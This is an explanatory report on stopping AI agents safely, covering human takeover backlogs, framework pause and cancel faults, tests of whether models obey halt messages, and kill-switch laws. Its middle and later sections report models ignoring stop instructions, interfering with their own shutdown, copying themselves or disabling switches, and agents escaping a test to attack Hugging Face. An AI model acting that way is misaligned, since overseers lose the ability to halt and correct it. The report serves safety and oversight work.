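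For the supplier job, the harness could send the question to a clerk and let the agent carry on with supplier 182. If the clerk hasn't answered by the time the agent has dealt with the other records, the agent's permission runs out and the clean-up program prepares a handover record, with the unanswered question as the next decision. Without this limit, the task could stay in the input-required state over a long weekend, with payments on hold and no owner who knows about it.

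### A thousand requests at once

One clerk can deal with one stopped agent in a few minutes. But suppose a company has 1,000 agents that depend on the same language model, and a fault makes them all ask for help at once. If each request takes 5 minutes and 12 people are available, clearing them takes

1,000 × 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 417 minutes,

or about 7 hours. On average, an agent waits almost three and a half hours before anybody looks at its request. This is the kind of backlog that held up Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

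A stop state therefore has to stay safe for the whole wait in the queue as well as the takeover itself. Suppose 1,000 agents request a takeover and twelve people can deal with 144 of them in the first hour. If each stop state is safe for an hour, which would be plenty for a single agent, the other 856 will stop being safe before a person has dealt with them.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

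| Situation | Time to clear 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 12 people, 5 minutes each | 7 hours |
| 12 people, 15 minutes each | 21 hours |
| 12 people, 5 minutes each, with 100 other requests arriving every hour | About 23 hours |
| 84 people, 5 minutes each | 1 hour |

Five minutes may well be too short, given that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves at least 15 minutes to get a feel for a process they already knew. The backlog in the third row takes so long to clear because other requests use 100 of the 144 places in each hour, leaving only 44. Staff who look comfortably busy on a normal day may have little capacity to spare in an emergency.

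Few companies will keep 84 people on standby for a fault, but the 12 they have can use the deadline in each handover record to handle urgent jobs first. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 jobs must be dealt with within an hour and the others can wait until tomorrow. Staff who take requests in random order will reach only about 14 of the urgent jobs in time, whereas sorting by deadline would let them finish all 100 in 45 minutes.

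A manager can also answer many requests with one decision. If the same outage stopped all 1,000 agents, the manager can decide that those with intact data should resume when the model is available again. Two people might spend half an hour checking that decision, which is still far quicker than answering 1,000 requests separately. But a mistake would affect every job, so the first group to restart should be small, perhaps 20 agents.

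## Do current AI agents and their software stop when told to?

A clerk who takes over the supplier job relies on the agent having stopped. Whether it has stopped depends partly on the framework that runs the agent's tools and partly on the language model that chooses what to do next. The model can ignore a request to stop even if the framework is sound, and if the model complies, the framework can still let work already under way continue. Researchers have tested the two separately.

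### What a pause or a cancellation should guarantee

Most frameworks let a developer pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel a run, or set a time limit. Khan sets out four conditions that people tend to assume these controls meet:

- While the run waits for approval, nothing that the approval covers happens.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- When the run resumes, no action happens twice.
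- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of the run arrives.

No framework formally guarantees all these conditions. Khan infers them from the controls' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing "graph execution at specific points", which suggests that the whole run waits.

Khan tested six frameworks, counting the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph separately. The test programs contained no language model, so the results concern only the frameworks. The programs ran a few plain functions, each of which wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

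| Fault | Frameworks that showed it | Other frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| An action runs during an approval pause | LangGraph (both versions), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI only lets a person review an action afterwards |
| A step repeats when the run resumes | LangGraph (both versions) | LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI passed, and CrewAI was not testable |
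| An effect arrives after a cancellation | All six, for at least some tools | None |
| An effect arrives after a timeout | LangGraph (both versions), Microsoft | LlamaIndex and OpenAI passed, and CrewAI reported the timeout late |

### How the controls fail

Frameworks often run independent parts of a step in parallel, and a pause for approval stops only the part that contains it. Suppose the agent has changed all 300 records and asks a clerk for permission to finish the job, while a parallel part of the same step e-mails the suppliers to promise payment tonight. The clerk refuses because one number looks wrong, but the e-mails have already gone out. Refusing faster would not help, because in Khan's tests the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could refuse.

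Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval pause, and ran them in LangGraph to find out which actions take effect without waiting for a decision. All 577 actions in the same parallel step as the pause did. None of the 363 actions after the pause on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in a later step. A developer can therefore make an action wait for approval by placing it after the pause on the same path. This is harder when a model calls several tools at once, because its calls then determine what runs in parallel.

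Repeated steps have a different cause. LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning. Suppose a step sends one cent to supplier 12 to test the new account, then asks a clerk whether it arrived. When the clerk answers, the step restarts and sends a second cent. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and a developer can avoid it by putting the payment in a separate step before the question.

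If somebody cancels the run while a tool is writing record 181, the framework may report the cancellation at once and the write may still go through, much as a command kept running after an abort in Joshi's harness. Whether this happens depends on how the developer wrote the tool, which the person cancelling is unlikely to know. The Python frameworks that Khan checked could interrupt a *coroutine* (a function that hands control back to the surrounding program whenever it has to wait) but not a tool running on a separate thread, which is a common arrangement. In JavaScript, even the equivalent of a coroutine kept running.

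A timeout can mislead people in the same way. For example, a framework might stop waiting for a bank update after 30 seconds and report a timeout, but the update goes through ten seconds later. Anyone who trusts the report and resends the update may apply it twice. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the overdue work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer finds out about the problem before anything runs.

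Some teams might turn to a *durable-execution engine*, software that records the result of every completed step so that a job can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known one. It didn't repeat completed steps, but parallel actions still ran during an approval pause, and effects could still arrive after a cancellation or a timeout. Temporal's documentation contains no guarantee against either problem.

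### How often does an action escape approval?

Khan also measured how often real models triggered the approval fault. In ten tasks written for the purpose, each model had one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools. GPT-4o requested the consequential action and a lookup in the same turn in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Khan then chose three tasks that tended to produce such requests and ran each task 100 times per model in LangGraph, using four models. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect while approval was pending. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model always requested one tool at a time and had none.

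Every parallel request led to an escape, but the test's design made that almost certain. Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, the arrangement that failed all 577 times. The random workflows suggest that an approval placed directly before the action would have held it, and only the lookups would have run during the pause. The 215 escapes therefore measure how often these models make parallel requests in tasks chosen to provoke them. A carefully built product could have far fewer escapes.

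Ordinary work rarely triggered the fault. On retail and airline episodes from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Of the 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those 71 also included a harmless lookup. Nine of them, all from GPT-4o, contained two or more changes. This combination is more dangerous because approving or rejecting one change may not hold back the other.

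The models behave this way on those tasks, but the frameworks don't enforce it. When Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are fairly common. According to τ-bench's reference answers, 45 of its 115 retail tasks need at least two changes.

### Bug reports and fixes

Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, filed between March 2025 and May 2026 by users of LangGraph and LlamaIndex. Some described steps that ran twice or runs that continued after being cancelled. None described an action taking effect while someone was still deciding about it, though a user could easily miss such a failure or blame the tool.

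Most of the reports concern LangGraph. Khan wrote in July 2026 that its maintainers had merged a partial fix for runs with a single pause and had closed three bugs involving parallel pauses that January. An issue about steps with two pauses remained open. Khan had also reported that LangGraph could lose track of a finished step if it crashed while saving a checkpoint. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the step and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed code changes would correct it.

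Any of these results may change with the next release, so a team that relies on a pause or cancel button should test the version it uses. This takes little effort because Khan's test programs are public and run without a language model.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. The developer adds about 20 lines of code through which every tool asks the gate for permission before it acts. Each request contains the number of the run and a key that stays the same whenever the agent tries the same action again. The gate goes through these checks in order:

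1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action once, it refuses.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval and nobody has decided yet, it holds the action.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool goes ahead.

A hold pauses only the action awaiting approval, so the agent can keep reading and planning. If nobody answers, the action waits indefinitely unless a separate program rejects it after a deadline. Approving it after that has no effect.

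With the gate in place, no action escaped in any of the 1,200 live runs, and the gate blocked every fault that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval, it also released all 20 legitimate changes, adding about a thousandth of a second to each. Khan built the gate and ran all of these tests.

The guarantee holds only if every tool with external effects goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one, its actions bypass the gate. The operating system can make such a tool fail visibly by blocking every network connection except the one to the gate, but tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions. An action must also keep the same key when the framework repeats a step. If the framework generates a new key, the gate treats the repeat as a new action and lets it through. Khan's integrations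 avoid this by naming the key after the action, which for the supplier job could be "release Monday's hold".

A tool can also stall after the gate releases it. If somebody cancels the run while the tool is stalled, the tool still acts when it resumes, as in Kleppmann's case of the expired lease. The database or payment system therefore still has to check the permission itself.

### Asking a running model to stop

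Even perfect controls in a framework don't determine what the model does when someone simply asks it to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested this with a short job in which an agent checked a server's disk space, memory, workload and busiest programs, then wrote a summary. After the agent's first or second command, it received an instruction to issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The instruction appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

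GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of the 40 trials. They ran another 2.5 commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They acknowledged the message every time it was in the conversation, but only after finishing their checks, and never mentioned it when it was in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the message in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none.

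How often a model obeyed at one moment didn't predict how often it would at another. Munirathinam also had a server announce, as the agent connected, that it did not allow automated access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and Gemini in 11, although Gemini had obeyed more often in the middle of a job. A company would have to test its own model in the situation where the company expects to give the order.

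An agent may be right to ignore a halt message in a command's output, because anyone who can write to a file that the agent reads could put one there. Perez's example of the agent that shut itself down for a stranger shows the risk of obeying. The trials with a message in the conversation test obedience more fairly, and the two OpenAI models failed those too. The job was also very short, so some of these agents may have been finishing up with a command or two. A longer job would have shown whether they would have stopped at all.

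Newer models have since superseded all three. The most recent model in Munirathinam's study, Claude Sonnet 5, was tested only in a mock task where the halt appeared in a tool's output, and it stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials. Santos-Grueiro's tests of 2026 models are more encouraging, because the three stronger models almost always held back once they were notified that they no longer had approval. Their instructions had said that they could make changes only while the approval held, whereas nobody had prepared Munirathinam's agents for a halt. It may therefore help to tell an agent in advance what a stop message looks like and where it will come from, though neither study tested this directly. In other experiments that Munirathinam cites, some models interfered with their own shutdown.

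### Ending the loop instead

The harness can stop an agent regardless of what the model does. Munirathinam added a program that reads every tool result before the model does and ends the agent's loop as soon as it finds the halt message. It stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models. When stopping was left to the same models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 stops.

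Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because a model that gets no further turns can't continue. The trials do show that the program worked with the different ways six models call tools, and that it stopped none of the 60 runs that contained no halt message.

If a program obeys any halt message in a tool result, anyone who can get text into a tool result can stop it. In the supplier job, a forger could stop the agent by putting the message in a letter. With payments on hold, this would cause only a delay, but it would be better to send the order to the harness through a channel that suppliers' documents can't reach. The program also can't interrupt a slow tool, because it has to wait for the tool to return its result. Interrupting the tool requires the framework's cancel function, which has all the faults that Khan found.

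### Letting the agent quit

An agent can also decide to stop, for example when supplier 181 has sent two sets of bank details. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents stop more often if their instructions mention that option. They ran 12 models through 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools. The user's request always leaves out something important. In one scenario, the user wants to send all their bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

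When it was unclear which address should receive a bitcoin transfer, an agent with ordinary instructions sent the bitcoin to the first one. When told it could quit at any time, it recognised the ambiguity but still sent the bitcoin. It stopped and asked which address to use only when its instructions said it must quit if it needed more information or could not rule out harm.

Across the 12 models, these strict instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.17 for mere permission. Helpfulness, measured on the same scale, fell by only 0.03. The results for individual models varied widely:

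| Model, with strict instructions | Tasks it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The six proprietary models' helpfulness scores fell by an average of 0.10. The six open models' scores rose slightly, but most of these models hardly ever quit, so including them lowers the average loss while providing little evidence about the effect of quitting.

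Telling agents to quit when in doubt would probably reduce helpfulness more in everyday work than in the tests. Every test scenario gave the agent a reason to hesitate, so Bonagiri and colleagues could not measure how often it would quit when nothing was wrong. Most models started with a helpfulness score of about 1 out of 3, so their scores had little room to fall. In the supplier job, an agent that must quit whenever it can't rule out harm might never get past the first record, since any new account number could be a forger's. An instruction to set the doubtful record aside, ask a clerk and carry on with the next one would suit the job better. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking, requesting permission and ending the task.

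### Interruptions in a broader test

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each of its 1,072 generated scenarios, an agent works with simulated tools while another model, playing the user, pressures it to do something unsafe. The scenarios cover 16 kinds of risk, with 67 for each. One is interruption failure, which belongs to a group of risks where the agent responds badly to monitoring, interruption, correction or auditing.

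On average, the 12 models behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. Interruption failure was one of the less frequent risks, while trusting misleading information was the most frequent, at 77.9%. Jia and colleagues suggest that models do better when the boundary is clear, and an order to stop is a very clear one. If so, the agent in the supplier job is more likely to go wrong by believing a forged letter than by ignoring the clerk who tells it to stop.

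The runs were short, with at most four exchanges between user and agent. When Jia and colleagues allowed ten exchanges in 180 of the scenarios, the overall share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, so short tests may understate how often agents that work for hours act unsafely. A language model judged the runs. Human reviewers agreed with it in 78% of their individual judgments, and with each other in 80% of cases.

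### Halting and the state left behind

Munirathinam counted an agent as stopped only if it ran no further commands. An agent that used one more command to save its log or restore a payment hold would have failed, even though the proposed standard for the halt message allows "the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". The test job only read information from a server, so stopping partway could not leave anything half-changed.

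The safety score in Bonagiri and colleagues' study depends on how risky the agent's tool calls were. An agent with 300 suppliers to update could get full marks by updating 180 correctly and then quitting, even if its explanation didn't mention the other 120. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the judge could see what the simulated tools had changed, but it assessed whether the agent had behaved unsafely, not whether a person could take over the job afterwards.

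Khan's tests come closer because they show whether anything arrives after the stop. An accurate handover record needs that information, but it doesn't establish that the remaining state is safe. Mohammadi and colleagues examined what remained after a run by counting duplicates and unfinished compensations, but they made tools fail rather than ordering the agent to stop.

A company can test what state its own agent leaves behind when stopped. It could run the supplier task on a copy of the database, stop the agent after a random record and wait a few minutes for late requests to arrive. A clerk who has seen only the handover record would then say which accounts are new and whether payments are on hold, and someone else would check the answers against the database.

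## What do laws and official guidance require of a stop?

A company that tests the state its agent leaves behind does more than most laws require. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and corporate frameworks and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of the seven, the EU AI Act and one law each from Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or its use, for example by letting an authority order a company to suspend it. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume.

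A rule can require the ability to halt, a safe state after the halt, or some form of recovery. The table compares two sets of EU rules, a guidance document (the 2026 Singapore Consensus) and a bill in the US Congress (the AI Kill Switch Act).

| Text | Ability to halt | Safe state after halting | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required for high-risk systems | Required, but not defined | Overseers must be able to reverse an output |
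| EU trading rules | Firms must be able to cancel all open orders | Not part of the kill function | Trading venues can cancel completed trades after a malfunction of their own |
| Singapore Consensus | Recommended, along with pausing and redirecting | Operators should be able to stop the agent "safely" | Whoever controls the agent's environment should revert its effects when necessary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Required of the largest providers | The regulator must consider backup systems | No rule for restarting |

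### The EU AI Act

The stop provision in the European Commission's *Article 14* covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The supplier agent is probably outside the rule, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and policing.

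Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider has to build in a way to stop the system, and the organisation that uses the system assigns the people who may stop it. The article doesn't define a safe state or set how long the system must stay in one. Suppose an agent that screens 300 job applicants is stopped after it has rejected 180. The other 120 are waiting for an answer, and some of the 180 may have been rejected by mistake. The overseers must be able to reverse the system's output, but withdrawing a rejection does little for an applicant who has since taken another job. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the agent should hold all rejections until a person has checked them.

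These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

According to Perez, no public authority may use the stop that Article 14 requires. National authorities can restrict or recall a system, and the Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Goryachev, writing on a personal website, says the Commission's power over models begins on 2 August 2026. Withdrawing a model would interrupt the agents that depend on it, whatever stage of their work they had reached.

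### Cancelled orders and open positions

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more exact about what has to stop. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires an investment firm to have a *kill functionality*, meaning that it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, on every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly in *Kill functionality* (2017).

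Cancelling an unexecuted order prevents its effect because the order has not reached its commit point, but cancelling does not undo completed trades. Suppose an algorithm has to buy 300,000 shares and then sell futures contracts to protect the firm against a fall in the share price. Somebody triggers the kill function when the algorithm has bought 180,000 shares and sold no futures. The kill function cancels the remaining orders, as it should, and leaves the firm with 180,000 unprotected shares.

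The kill function doesn't determine whether to keep, protect or sell those shares. Selling them all at once could push the price down, and the stopped algorithm shouldn't make the choice. The same regulation separately calls for controls after each trade to monitor market and credit risks. A trader can use that information to decide, but needs permission to trade after the algorithm's permission has ended.

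Trading venues also have a kill function. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue can cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them. This gives a firm a second way to stop if its own system fails. The venue can also cancel completed trades, but that clause covers malfunctions in the venue's systems, not in a member's algorithm.

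### Who has to put things back?

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing agents (steering committee of Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines *interruptibility* as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends that developers build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the organisations using the agent decide what triggers them.

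It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary. That may be the organisation using the agent, the platform provider or both. Sharing this responsibility could cause trouble in the supplier job if a cloud company runs the agent and the accounts department controls the database. Each might wait for the other to act, or the cloud company might restore the old numbers without knowing that a fraudster had supplied some of them. The contract should therefore specify who may start a reversal and who must carry it out.

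Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some actions are irreversible. The practices they collect include Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group actions so that people can reverse them together. Like the compensations in a saga, undo stacks help with records and reservations but can't recall a payment. IBM's *containment ladder* is useful earlier because it starts by slowing the agent's tool calls and isolating sensitive resources, and reserves a kill switch for critical cases.

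The companion report leaves the retirement of agents to future work. Retirement includes revoking agents' credentials, ending their sub-agents and background tasks, and preserving evidence. A company may also need to take these steps after an ordinary stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives received this bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Goryachev placed it with the House Committee on Homeland Security in early September. In the draft that its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has these main terms:

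- **Who it covers:** companies that offer other people an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology.
- **What they must be able to do:** stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.
- **Who may order a stop:** the Secretary of Homeland Security, after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The action ordered must be proportionate to the incident.
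- **What follows an order:** the company preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied. The department then verifies this.
- **Appeals:** the company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. It can also go to a federal appeals court.
- **Penalties:** up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

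A covered incident includes unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes interference with a shutdown instruction and "loss of control". The draft defines loss of control as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend. This definition is so broad that it might cover an agent that merely misunderstood its task.

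The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, so it may not cover the incident that lawmakers cited in support of the bill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cyber-security test got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Because the attack began in a test but harmed an outside company, a court might have to decide whether the exclusion applied.

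The department must consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the draft doesn't require a provider to bring its customers' unfinished jobs to a safe state. If a provider cut off the model after record 180, any notice the accounts department got about the order would not show which records had changed or whether the payment hold was in force.

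### Arguments for and against a mandatory halt

Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. They also argue that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes work.

A government order would probably come too late to be the first response, because an official must first consult two others and find that an incident has already occurred. According to Goryachev, OpenAI told members of Congress on 2 September that the people watching its agents have 30 minutes to verify a safety alert. At one write every two seconds, the supplier agent could make 900 changes in that time, three times as many as the whole job requires. The bill might still help by making providers build and maintain a stop that they can use sooner.

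Models might also resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns of this and reports that people have caught models trying all three. A provider can cut off the servers it controls without the model's cooperation, but that would not stop a copy running elsewhere. The switch is therefore still useful, but not sufficient on its own.

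The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch* reports that technology companies have argued that any slowdown in the United States would help Chinese developers, who would carry on. That argument applies more to limits on developing new models than to an emergency stop for a model that has already done serious harm. The Logic calls the bill's prospects unclear.

The most important objection for stop states is disruption to customers, which TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) also raises. Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that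 prompted the order.

If the supplier agent had depended on Fable 5, it would have stopped even though neither the agent nor the company had done anything wrong. The hold on payments was safe for about two days, but this interruption lasted nearly three weeks, so the company would have needed a simple program or another model to finish the job.

### Were harmful systems stopped in practice?

Perez also examined how often people stop harmful AI systems. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the other 1,400 independently, and resolved their disagreements by rules fixed in advance. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 of those 1,400 incidents, which left 1,213.

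No stop occurred in 972 of these, or about 80%. That doesn't mean a stop was always unavailable:

| Incidents without a stop | Number |
|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it | 506 |
| Somebody would first have had to build the technology | 126 |

Providing a stop button doesn't ensure that anybody will press it. Perez recounts that in February 2026, a man was trapped in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, for more than twenty minutes while people passed him without using the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

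Only 32 of the 241 stops that did occur came from a built-in technical cut-off. Companies, courts, public authorities and infrastructure providers carried out the rest, which supports the case for giving someone clear authority to stop a system. Among systems that act with little supervision, however, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Fifteen of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents like the one in the supplier job.

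The 80% also comes from a catalogue of things that went wrong, which is less likely to include an agent that somebody stopped before it did any harm. The two models agreed on whether a stop had occurred in about 80% of incidents, but on whether one was feasible in only about 60%. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, which raises the figure of 506. None of the main questions covered the state things were in after the 241 stops.

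### Rules for the time after a stop

Older safety rules cover work already under way more fully. Perez notes that when the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". Operators had to make a specified list of corrections before the aircraft could fly again, and the order set no date for the fleet's return.

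Regulators have also responded to stop states that didn't last. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes, which relied on a locomotive for air. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Canada's transport department then banned railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

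A rule for agents could combine elements of both cases by letting a step in progress reach a designed stop state, requiring someone to monitor that state, and specifying what must be checked before the agent restarts.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations test the stop before giving agents access to any system. In a *stand-down drill*, the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. Agents that work as a team have to do the drill together. The article cites the attack on Hugging Face as the reason. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could easily have missed this coordination.

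The drill covers only the supplier agent's permission and process, so the agent could pass even if a request to release the payments were still waiting in another system, or if the hold were no longer in place. The company should add checks for late requests and for whether the hold is still in place.
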